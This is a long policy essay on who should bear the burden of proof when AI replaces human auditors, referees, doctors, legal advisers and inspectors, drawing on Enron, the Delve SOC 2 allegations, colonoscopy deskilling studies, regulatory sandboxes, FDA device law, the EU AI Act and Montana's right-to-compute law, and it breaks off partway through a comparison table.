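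An outside auditor who knows that companies sometimes record sales early might check 60 random invoices from the last week of December. If the company issued 20,000 invoices that week and 15% of them are false, the chance of missing every false one is 0.85⁶⁰, or about 1 in 17,000. The auditor checks far fewer invoices than the AI but chooses which week to sample.

Letting the audit firm set the limit would solve this problem, but the company could still withhold some of its records from the software or replace an audit firm whose settings it disliked.

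### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Today's American rules on auditor independence largely date from the collapse of Enron, a Texas energy company that had kept debts off its accounts through partnerships it controlled. It went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it.

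Some people at Andersen had seen the problem. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from Enron matters. Andersen could also have stopped using software on Enron's audit if it had flagged the same accounting.

Auditors mostly policed themselves at the time, and large firms reviewed each other's work. Deloitte had reviewed Andersen and given it a clean report, which Andersen released a month after Enron's bankruptcy. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

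Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to a huge misstatement. The Act created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms, gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the company's board, and required each audit's lead partner to step aside after five years. It also banned auditors from selling the companies they audit many other services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems.

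That ban presumes bias, and the company cannot rebut the presumption. It disqualifies an auditor who also keeps a client's books even if the audit is flawless, and nobody has to prove bias. The evidence that consulting fees corrupt audits is mixed. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found in 2002 that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. But bias in a single audit is very hard to prove from outside, and the public learned about Bass only because Congress investigated a bankruptcy. If regulators treated AI the same way, a company could not use an AI it had configured itself, however well the AI did in trials.

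### The Delve affair

Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, sold software that it said used AI to get companies through security certifications in days instead of months. It mainly helped companies get SOC 2 reports, for which a certified public accountant (CPA) examines how well a company protects its data. Large customers often require these reports before they buy. State law reserves the examinations for licensed CPAs, according to Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*.

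In March 2026 an anonymous client of Delve, writing as DeepDelver, accused the company of faking compliance (*Delve*, 2026). The article alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, that audit firms signed them without real testing, and that clients received ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened. It drew on hundreds of reports listed in a spreadsheet that Delve had allegedly left open to the public. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports shared nearly identical language, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 of the more demanding reports, which cover how controls worked over a period of time, had the same conclusion, with the same word missing.

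Delve denied the allegations. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in a statement reposted by Infinity Compliance. It said that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the reports, that the ready-made evidence consisted of standard templates, and that customers could choose their own auditors. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Delve's founders called the articles a "coordinated smear campaign" in April. By then Y Combinator, a startup investor that had backed Delve, had dropped it from its directory. An audit firm that DeepDelver had named denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

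The templates could explain much of the repetition. Auditors reuse wording, so a missing word shows that somebody copied a sentence but doesn't prove that nobody examined the evidence. The more serious allegation, reported by IANS, is that Delve generated conclusions before the observation periods had ended. No auditor can honestly conclude in March that a control worked until June. But some of the leaked reports were apparently drafts, so the case depends on whether auditors later did their own tests and could have changed the conclusions.

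No court or regulator appears to have ruled by early December 2026 on who bears the burden of proof when AI replaces an auditor or certifier. ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reports that a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which hires people to train AI, also names Delve as a defendant because Delve had certified another company in the case. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main body, says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. It can act against its own members and refer unlicensed firms to state boards.

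### Was AI the problem?

If the allegations are true, AI had little to do with what went wrong. DeepDelver describes a product "practically devoid of any real AI", made up mostly of pre-filled forms. The product did include a chatbot, and more than half the time its answer to DeepDelver was that the evidence on the platform was insufficient. Those answers were apparently correct, but the chatbot could not block a certificate.

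The profession's ethics rules treat such arrangements as threats to independence. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns auditors about software vendors that set the audit fee, impose deadlines, promise a "clean audit" or charge the auditor for access to evidence. An auditor who cannot reduce a serious threat to an acceptable level must decline the work. In February 2026, before the Delve allegations, the same journal's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* warned that unrealistic deadlines could call an auditor's independence into question.

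AI may still have mattered as a sales pitch. According to DeepDelver, Delve's salespeople said its technology cut the client's work from hundreds of hours to ten. Without AI as an explanation, more customers might have asked how an auditor could check so much so quickly. Other customers may not have wanted to know. DeepDelver's own employer, for example, adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them.

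The two readings call for different evidence. If bad AI was the problem, a vendor could meet its burden of proof by showing that its software finds planted security flaws. If the problem was a lack of independence, that trial would prove very little, because the vendor would configure the software honestly for it. A better trial would give the software to people who are paid only if they get a pass, let them change whatever a real client could change, and then count the flaws it still finds. Even a good result wouldn't address the vendor's interest in keeping clients, which probably requires a rule like the ban in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In Gujarat, too, pollution auditors became more honest when the plants no longer chose and paid them.

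The affair is also a problem for defenders of human auditors. The law already required a licensed accountant to sign every SOC 2 report. If the allegations are true, accountants signed reports without exercising judgement, and people fear that editors will do the same when they click "agree" on an AI's rejections.

The AICPA responded by tightening the peer review of audit firms, in which accountants from one firm inspect another's work, normally once every three years. Its new guidance says that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If reviewers see warning signs, such as implausibly quick audits, they may select about five reports and compare their risk assessments, samples and tests, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Five reports are plenty if a firm copies everything, but if it copies only a fifth of its reports,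 the chance that five random ones include at least two copies is about 26%. Software could compare all of a firm's reports in minutes, so peer reviewers could make good use of AI here.

RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a press release from a firm in the same market, says the industry is repeating the mistakes that destroyed Andersen. The comparison is self-interested, but SOC 2 reports do still depend on accountants reviewing each other, much as company audits did when Deloitte reviewed and cleared Andersen. The PCAOB now inspects audits of listed companies, but not SOC 2 reports.

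### What regulators accept as evidence

American and British regulators let auditors use AI but do not let it give the audit opinion. In the United States, the firm signs the audit report and must name the partner in charge in a public filing. In Britain, the partner in charge signs in their own name on the firm's behalf, and the partner and the firm remain responsible for any work that AI agents did.

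The PCAOB has amended its standards to cover software that analyses large amounts of data, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors who use software to pick out unusual items must consider whether those items point to a misstatement, a weak control or a risk they had overlooked. If a company supplies electronic records that it received from someone else, such as a bank, the auditor must also assess whether the company could have altered them. These rules put the burden on the auditor to show that the evidence is reliable, whatever tool produced it, but they set no minimum accuracy for the tool.

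Investors can also sue the firm that signs an audit opinion. In December 2025 a federal judge in Delaware let investors proceed with a securities claim against the audit firm BDO (King & Spalding, *District of Delaware Denies BDO Motion to Dismiss Section 10(b) Claim* (2025)). In August 2026 another court refused to dismiss a claim against KPMG over its audits of Silicon Valley Bank, which had failed in 2023 (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Amend the Complaint* (2026)). Neither ruling found that the auditor had done anything wrong. The PCAOB can also bar a firm from auditing listed companies by revoking its registration, and in November 2026 it moved to revoke the registrations of 97 firms at once, its largest such action (O'Bannon, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (2026)). A software vendor that wanted to issue audit opinions would need to face comparable penalties.

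Critics doubt that firms can control the tools they already have. Germer's *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (2026) cites recent failures by large firms to catch AI hallucinations (invented facts or sources). In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of a fee of about US$290,000 for a government report with invented references. The report was consulting work rather than an audit, and better checking would have caught the errors, but an outside academic found them rather than the firm.

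There is little evidence on whether AI improves audits. In a 2022 article, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues used staff résumés to estimate how much 36 large American audit firms had invested in AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in that investment was associated with a 5% lower likelihood that a client would later have to correct its accounts. Firms that invest more in AI may also be better run in other ways, which could explain the result, and the data predate today's models. In 2025, the Financial Reporting Council reviewed Britain's six largest audit firms and found that they generally did not measure how automated tools affected audit quality.

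The PCAOB's 2025 inspections found significantly fewer cases of insufficient evidence than its 2024 inspections, when the rate was 39%, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Greater use of AI may have contributed, but so may other things, such as audit firms' response to earlier criticism. The firms could learn more about AI's effect by recording which errors the AI found, which the staff found, and which came to light only after the audit.

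### Should software test everything?

Auditors sample because checking every transaction by hand would cost too much. Software removes most of that cost, so its supporters argue that anyone who still samples should have to explain why. Suppose 20 of the million entries in a company's ledger are fraudulent. A random sample of 100 has about a 99.8% chance of missing all 20, while software can examine every entry.

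The software's false alarms weaken this argument. If it flags all 20 fraudulent entries and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, auditors have about 5,020 entries to investigate, which would take 1,255 hours at 15 minutes each. They might therefore check only 100 of the flagged entries at random, which would leave a 67% chance of missing every fraud. That is much better than the 99.8% chance when sampling 100 entries from the whole ledger, but far short of testing every entry. The software's real advantage is also smaller than these figures suggest, because auditors rarely sample the whole ledger at random and instead concentrate on large or unusual entries.

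A complete test of the ledger also cannot find what the company left out of it, and Enron's worst problems were debts missing from its balance sheet. It cannot detect false entries either if the supporting documents are also false. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine banks probably did not exist. Software that compared its ledger with the paperwork could have found a perfect match, so an auditor had to ask the banks directly. Other figures in the accounts are forecasts, such as how many of a bank's borrowers will fail to repay, and no past transaction can prove them right.

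Sampling has the same blind spots as testing every transaction, so these objections are only to dropping the auditor's other work. For routine entries, the case for testing everything is strong enough that a firm with suitable software should probably have to justify using a sample. Anyone who wants to cut the visits, the letters to banks or the sceptical questions to management should have to prove that the software finds what these checks would have found. Firms may be tempted to make such cuts anyway, because "we tested 100% of transactions" sounds more reassuring than the "test basis" in today's audit reports, even when the most important liability was never recorded as a transaction.

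## Staged trials and whether a replacement can be reversed

Whether a trial is worth running depends partly on how easily people can reverse the change afterwards. An audit firm that stops writing to its clients' banks can start again next year if its software works poorly, but a decision to stop training junior auditors will be much harder to undo.

### Precaution and permission

The *precautionary principle* holds that people should guard against a serious threat without waiting for proof that it is real. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, goes further and puts the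 burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. An editor who follows the Rio Declaration may refuse an AI reviewer on incomplete evidence of danger, while one who follows the Wingspread Statement must refuse it until its backers have met that burden.

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer defends the opposite rule in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models by default, and that society should deal with problems as they appear. Under this rule, anyone who wants to stop an invention in advance must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Thierer accepts precaution in extreme cases, such as catastrophic harm that nobody could reverse.

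The best objection to the precautionary principle, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that refusing a technology creates risks too. Blocking an AI that renews prescriptions protects some patients from its errors but leaves others without medicine, so a strict version of the principle forbids both blocking the AI and allowing it. Defenders of the principle can reply that one harm is worse than the other, but then they are weighing H against L, as in the threshold formula, and the principle adds little.

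Permissionless innovation works only if somebody notices the harm it causes and can still repair it. Customers soon abandon a bad restaurant-booking app, but the abuses at some of Colorado's funeral homes went unnoticed for years.

### What a trial is worth

Both rules are mainly about whether to go ahead, but a committee can often try an AI first and decide later. Suppose that replacing a journal's referees with an AI has a 60% chance of being an improvement worth 10 and a 40% chance of being a mistake that costs 20. Keeping the referees is worth 0. Adopting the AI outright is worth

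0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2,

so the committee should refuse. Now suppose that a trial costs 1 and reveals the truth. If the journal can bring its referees back, it will keep a good AI and drop a bad one, so the trial is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = +5.

If the referees will not come back, the journal learns that it has made a mistake but has to live with it. The trial is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 − 1 = −3.

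Most changes fall somewhere between fully reversible and irreversible. If R is the loss from going back, the trial is worth 5 − 0.4R, which is positive as long as R is below 12.5. The committee can therefore accept a trial even if going back would mean quite a large loss.

The committee also has to learn something from the trial. If it learns nothing and the AI stays, the trial is worth −3, even though the journal could have gone back. If the AI stops unless its backers have proved their case, and going back causes no further loss, the journal loses only 1, from running the trial. The rule for what happens after an inconclusive trial therefore decides who bears the burden of proof, and in this example the two rules differ in value by 2.

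### When a trial uses up the alternative

The trial itself can raise R. If a journal sends every paper to the AI, its referees take up other work, its doctoral students write no reports, and the publisher spends its budget for recruiting referees on something else. Suppose R rises by 5 for each year of the trial. A two-year trial is worth 5 − 0.4 × 10 = +1, and a three-year trial is worth 5 − 0.4 × 15 = −1. The third year might produce better evidence, but by then the journal would lose too much by acting on it. A journal that sent the AI only a fifth of its papers could continue the trial for years without losing its referees.

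The most direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done *without* AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, across 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced endoscopists, the share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible, according to Rogelberg (2025).

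If the patients in the two periods were alike, a drop of 6 percentage points means that about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the same doctors would have found in the earlier period. But nobody randomly assigned patients to the periods, so a change in who came for an unassisted examination, or a seasonal pattern, could explain some of the drop. The study also covered only one AI system, in one country.

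*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing reversal. In this Norwegian trial, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
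|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the beginning. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would make a trial easier to reverse.

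That is encouraging but unproven. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. All of them had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the trial cannot show what happens to a trainee who has never worked without AI. In both studies the AI only assisted the doctors, who kept doing colonoscopies throughout, whereas a referee replaced by an AI gets no practice.

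### Ways to divide the burden over time

The safest trial runs both systems side by side and lets only the human decision take effect, as KPMG did when its agents worked alongside an ordinary audit. This costs more than running either system alone, but the human experts stay in practice and the AI's backers get the comparison they need. A smaller version can continue after adoption. For example, a journal with 5,000 submissions a year could send a random tenth of them to two human referees each. People would then still write 1,000 reports a year, and the journal could see whether the AI was getting worse. Experts cited by The Decoder recommend something similar for doctors, including regular practice without AI.

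In a *regulatory sandbox*, an authority lets selected companies operate under a temporary waiver of some rule while it supervises them. A company needs less proof to enter than it would for permanent permission, but it has to produce evidence while it operates there. Under the Utah Code, officials can immediately remove a company from the state's general sandbox if they have evidence of significant harm to a consumer. A company that leaves has 30 days to report any harm, lawsuits and complaints.

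Sandboxes can also test the existing rule. The Pioneer Institute, a think tank that favours sandboxes, gives the example of Homie, a property startup that Utah exempted from a ban on estate agencies owning title companies, which check who owns a property. The state office that runs the sandbox says Homie saved consumers more than $13 million. That is evidence that the ban cost consumers money, but it doesn't show whether the ban also protected some of them.

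An *expiry date* ends the permission unless somebody renews it, so the burden of proof returns to the backers on a known date. Utah's agreements with AI companies last no more than 12 months, and a company may request one 12-month extension, according to the Utah Code's *Program extension* (2026). But a short limit can leave too little time to gather evidence. For example, a permit for AI mammography on these terms would expire before researchers could count all the interval cancers.

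Insurance makes a company pay for risk while the evidence is still coming in. If an insurer expects two claims of $500,000 for every 100,000 prescriptions an AI renews, it has to charge at least $10 per renewal, and a company with a safer AI should pay less. But the insurer needs a record of claims to set that price, and a new AI has none. Insurance also does little about harms that nobody claims for, such as when an AI rejects a good paper.

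A *bond* is money that a company deposits in advance and loses if its project causes harm. In 1990, the economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed that firms whose projects might damage the environment deposit enough to cover the worst likely damage, and get the money back as they show that the damage will be smaller. If an AI reviewer failed, the bond could pay to recruit human referees again.

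A bond can also reveal what a company privately believes. Suppose a company earns 5 if the journal keeps its AI and forfeits 10 if the trial shows that the AI is worse than the referees. A company that is 90% sure of success expects to gain 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5. A company that thinks it has a 50% chance expects to lose 2.5, and will probably not enter the trial. A university group with a good AI and no money will probably not enter either, unless someone else pays its bond. The bond also works only if someone checks the AI's decisions, because otherwise no company will forfeit it.

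### Complaints in Utah's legal sandbox

Utah's Supreme Court has also run a sandbox for legal services since 2020. It lets non-lawyers own legal businesses, and lets trained non-lawyers or software provide some legal help. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that these businesses had delivered 76,216 services and drawn 14 complaints by January 2024. Nine of the complaints concerned harms the court had defined, such as a wrong legal result or an unnecessary purchase.

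There was one complaint for every 5,444 services and one harm-related complaint for every 8,468. The evaluation's own figure is one complaint per 4,011 services, which would mean 19 complaints. The rate had been higher in June 2022, at one per 2,123 (LawNext, 2022).

The number of complaints may understate the harm, because clients cannot complain about mistakes they never discover. If only one in a hundred harmed clients complained, the nine complaints would mean 900 harmed clients, or about one for every 85 services. Audits would be better evidence, because an auditor can find errors that the client missed. The sandbox's staff completed only three audits, which found no substantial harm.

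The sandbox also lacks a baseline for comparison because, according to Cornett and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks equivalent data on ordinary legal services. The study that LawNext reported on nonetheless concluded that the sandbox's businesses did not draw substantially more complaints than lawyers do.

The complaints provide even less evidence about AI. Lawyers, their employees, and form-filling software with a lawyer involved delivered about 79% of the services. The court authorised only one business that planned to work with little or no involvement from lawyers, and that business withdrew without serving any clients.

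Evidence of benefit is just as thin. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2026), in a later part of the same evaluation, estimate that the sandbox produced $1.17 to $1.71 of social value for every dollar invested in its first three years. They had to assign money values to outcomes that have no market price, and their institute, IAALS, had designed the model on which Utah largely based the sandbox. An interim report in the Utah Supreme Court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026) papers found that none of the new business structures had yet demonstrated a measurable effect on access to justice.

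### Pilots that nobody judges

A sceptic could object that pilots become permanent without anyone ever judging them. By the time a pilot is due to end, customers rely on the service and the companies have money to lose, so extending it is easier than closing it. Utah's legal sandbox offers some support for this objection. The state's supreme court approved it for two years, then extended it to seven after about eight months (Utah Courts, *Utah Supreme Court to Extend Regulatory Sandbox to Seven Years*, 2021). The chief justice reasonably said that the reforms needed time to work, but the court had little evidence at that point beyond an absence of observed harm. The office running the sandbox later stopped publishing its detailed monthly reports and took the old ones off its website, although it has since resumed posting a shorter set of figures.

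The court also tightened the rules in September 2024, when it began requiring businesses to show that they would reach people in Utah whom the legal market served poorly. The ABA Journal's *Nearly 30 legal entities may leave Utah’s regulatory sandbox program* reported that at least 27 participants might have to leave as a result. The burden was now on the businesses to show a benefit, so nobody had to prove that they had harmed anyone. The sandbox itself is still a temporary pilot, due to end in 2027.

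The objection applies better to what may replace the sandbox. A draft report in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) papers recommends exempting legal software, including AI, from the ban on unauthorised legal practice if it carries certain disclaimers. The draft also acknowledges that the sandbox never produced a service that worked with little or no involvement from lawyers, and that "it is not possible to glean much from an absence of data". AI legal tools could therefore get lasting permission after a seven-year trial that never tested the most autonomous kind.

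The working group replies that people already use general chatbots to draft court papers, so keeping the ban would not keep untested AI away from them. That is a fair point about what AI should be compared with, but a tenant who reads a disclaimer that AI can make mistakes still does not know how often it makes them. Colorado has chosen a more cautious policy. For three years, its regulator will not prosecute companies that meet certain conditions, including taking reasonable steps to reduce errors. Somebody will have to revisit the question after that, and the policy will help only if they have evidence collected by then.

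Collecting evidence takes staff. Utah's legal sandbox usually had two full-time employees and a volunteer board to supervise dozens of businesses. The state's separate AI office had five people for three companies, according to the August draft. A legislature or journal that wants to judge the AI properly should set aside money for an evaluation before the pilot starts, while refusing the AI would disappoint only the people who proposed it.

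## How current law assigns the burden

When even a well-funded evaluation is inconclusive, the law often decides whether people may use the AI. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a single rule for this. Some laws require the developer to prove its case to a regulator before sale, while others let the developer declare that it has complied. Product liability law mostly applies only after somebody is hurt and sues. A few new American laws require the government to justify any restriction.

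### Medical devices: proof before sale

Under American law, software that diagnoses or treats disease can be a medical device. For the riskiest devices, the maker must give the FDA "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness before selling them. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company cannot sell the device, as has been the case with drugs since 1962. But the standard is looser than the one for drugs, because the FDA can accept studies without matched control groups and well-documented case histories, though not isolated case reports or unsupported opinions.

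Most devices that need review take the easier route of clearance, in which they are compared with a product already on sale. Software that reads mammograms could pass by matching earlier software, even if nobody had compared either with a radiologist. Since 2022, a company has also been able to get a plan for future changes approved in advance and then update its software within that plan without applying again.

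Congress exempted some software altogether in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) outlines the four-part test for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines, and make recommendations to a health professional. That professional must be able to check the basis for each recommendation rather than rely mainly on it. Mammography software fails the test because it reads images. An AI that renews prescriptions before any doctor has looked at them should fail too, although the FDA does not plan to intervene in Utah's pilot.

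Device law comes close to distinguishing software that assists a doctor from software that replaces one. The maker of an exempt tool doesn't have to prove anything to the FDA, because a doctor is expected to catch the tool's mistakes. In 2022 the FDA, worried about automation bias, treated software that gave only a single recommendation as a device.

The agency relaxed this position in January 2026. It will no longer enforce the rule for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The developer first decides whether only one is appropriate, and a review might have caught an error in that judgement. A day later the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*). Makers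 of devices that need review still have the burden of proof but have less public guidance on how to meet it.

### The EU AI Act: the developer's own declaration

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in eight listed areas, such as employment, education, public benefits and law enforcement, and AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. Their developers must manage risks, use suitable data, allow human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

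The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that developers assess their own compliance in seven of the eight areas. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessor if the developer has not fully applied official technical standards. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes how a self-assessing developer checks its quality management, technical documents and design process. The developer then signs a declaration. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the system keeps learning after sale and the developer planned for the change in the original assessment.

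The developer has a burden of proof, because a regulator can later ask it to demonstrate that the system complies. But until a regulator asks, the developer only has to satisfy itself. It may even conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for instance because the system only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The European Commission's *Article 6* rules out this exception for systems that profile people.

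These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the eight areas, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment bodies. Systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. American drug law was similarly lenient toward older products. The exemption gives AI developers a questionable incentive to sell early and change little.

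### American federal agencies

White House budget director Russell Vought's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets rules for the government's own use of AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its expected benefits against the agency's existing process. The EU's rules do not clearly require that comparison. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, offer human review and appeals where appropriate, and stop using AI that does not comply.

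The memorandum presumes that some uses, including medical diagnosis and benefit fraud detection, are high-impact. An official who disagrees about a particular system must explain why in writing. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work.

These duties would have addressed much of what went wrong with MiDAS, Michigan's fraud detection software. But the memorandum does not bind states, and its definition of AI excludes software that, like MiDAS, only follows rules written by people. Even a federal agency could therefore have run MiDAS without fulfilling these duties.

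Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs said it had complied, and filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact systems. NASA had one such system and had not completed its independent review. The Department of Energy reclassified two systems as not high-impact, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which freed them from the requirements. That may well have been correct, since an office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights, but the department that wanted to use the software also decided whether it had to meet a burden of proof.

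### The Product Liability Directive: help for the injured person

The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) will apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it (European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*). She does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.

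According to Product Law Perspective (2026), a court must presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer disobeyed a disclosure order, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage typically follows from such a defect.

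A further rule applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect or a causal link is *likely*, and the court must presume it. According to DataGuidance, she must argue that the difficulties are excessive but need not prove it or explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. English criminal courts, by contrast, presumed that the Post Office's software was reliable while the Post Office held the records of the software's errors.

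Making claims easier to prove can also make products safer. Suppose an AI causes €5 million of injuries a year, and a repair costing €3 million a year would prevent them. If victims can prove only 40% of their claims by value, the manufacturer pays €2 million in compensation and saves money by not making the repair. If the presumptions raise that share to 80%, it pays €4 million, so the repair is cheaper.

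But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data. A scientist whose paper an AI wrongly rejected could not use it, nor could someone who lost money because software falsely accused her of fraud. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made other claims about harm from AI easier to prove, including some discrimination claims. It would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) notes that people can still bring contractual and other claims outside the Product Liability Directive, but without its presumptions.

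### Montana: the state must justify a restriction

Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law requires government limits on the private use of computing for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" (Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025)). The interest must be of the highest order, and the state must have no less restrictive way to achieve it (Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025)).

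American courts usually uphold an economic regulation unless the challenger shows that it has no rational basis. Montana's law shifts that burden to the government and sets a very high standard, close to the one courts apply to censorship. It turns Thierer's case for permissionless innovation into law. Under the threshold formula, the law makes sense if blocking a good AI usually does far more harm than allowing a bad one. That is plausible for a model someone trains at home but much less plausible for an AI that prescribes blood thinners.

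The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) may do little for a company that wants to replace a licensed professional, because it protects only *lawful* purposes. If state law reserves a task for licence holders, the state can argue that unlicensed software has no lawful purpose to protect. The company would reply that this lets the state avoid the Act's test by banning an activity. The Act strengthens that reply by grounding the right in the state constitution's protection of property and expression. But the Act is an ordinary statute, which a later legislature could amend. It also limits only the government, so a journal or a private hospital could still refuse to use any AI.

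### A proposal to make high-risk AI unlawful until licensed

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, the law professors Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose almost the opposite of Montana's rule. They would presume that a high-risk AI system is unlawful until its developer justifies it. To get a licence, the developer would have to show that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction. They want these justifications, or at least summaries of them, to be public. They call the EU's AI Act a "timid" step in this direction.

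Malgieri and Pasquale argue that fines come too late and that companies treat small ones as a cost of doing business. Banning a product that people already use can also hurt them. When Italy's privacy regulator blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, in 2023, some users were distressed. They think the ban was justified but that requiring proof in advance would have spared the regulator from choosing between two harms. This argument is weaker for software that users can easily replace.

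The cost of licensing may favour large companies. If an application costs €2 million whatever the company's size, a developer with a million customers pays €2 for each, while one with 10,000 pays €200. Waiting for a licence also does harm if the AI is good. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest using licence fees to fund the regulator, which could shorten the wait, as drug companies' fees helped to do at the FDA. But higher fees would put small developers at a greater disadvantage.

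They would therefore start with the largest companies, for example by requiring proof once a system affects more than a million people. But they concede that a start-up's software for scoring students could be very risky, so they favour lighter duties for small companies over exemptions. The size threshold suits gatekeeping institutions poorly, because an AI could replace every referee at a journal with 5,000 submissions a year and still affect far fewer than a million people.

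Malgieri and Pasquale count the support of some leading AI developers as a point in favour of licensing. Friedman would have been more suspicious of that support, and a legislature should at least ask whether the requirements would keep out dangerous systems or merely new competitors.

### An AI building inspector

Suppose a city wants an AI to approve the frames and wiring of new houses from photographs, without an inspector's visit. In a trial on houses with known defects, the AI misses 36 of 300 dangerous defects (12%) and human inspectors miss 30 of another 300 (10%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 percentage points in the AI's favour to 7 points against it. The city would accept a miss rate up to 3 points higher than the inspectors', so the trial does not show whether the AI is good enough.

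Applying each approach to the same trial shows how much depends on who bears the burden of proof, even though device law does not cover buildings and not all the other rules would apply in this city.

| Approach | Who has to prove what | What happens after this trial |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale, as for the riskiest medical devices | The vendor must show a regulator that the AI is safe and effective | The city keeps its inspectors |
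| Self-assessment, as in the EU AI Act | The vendor must document why it thinks the AI complies | The vendor can sell the AI if it judges 12% acceptable |
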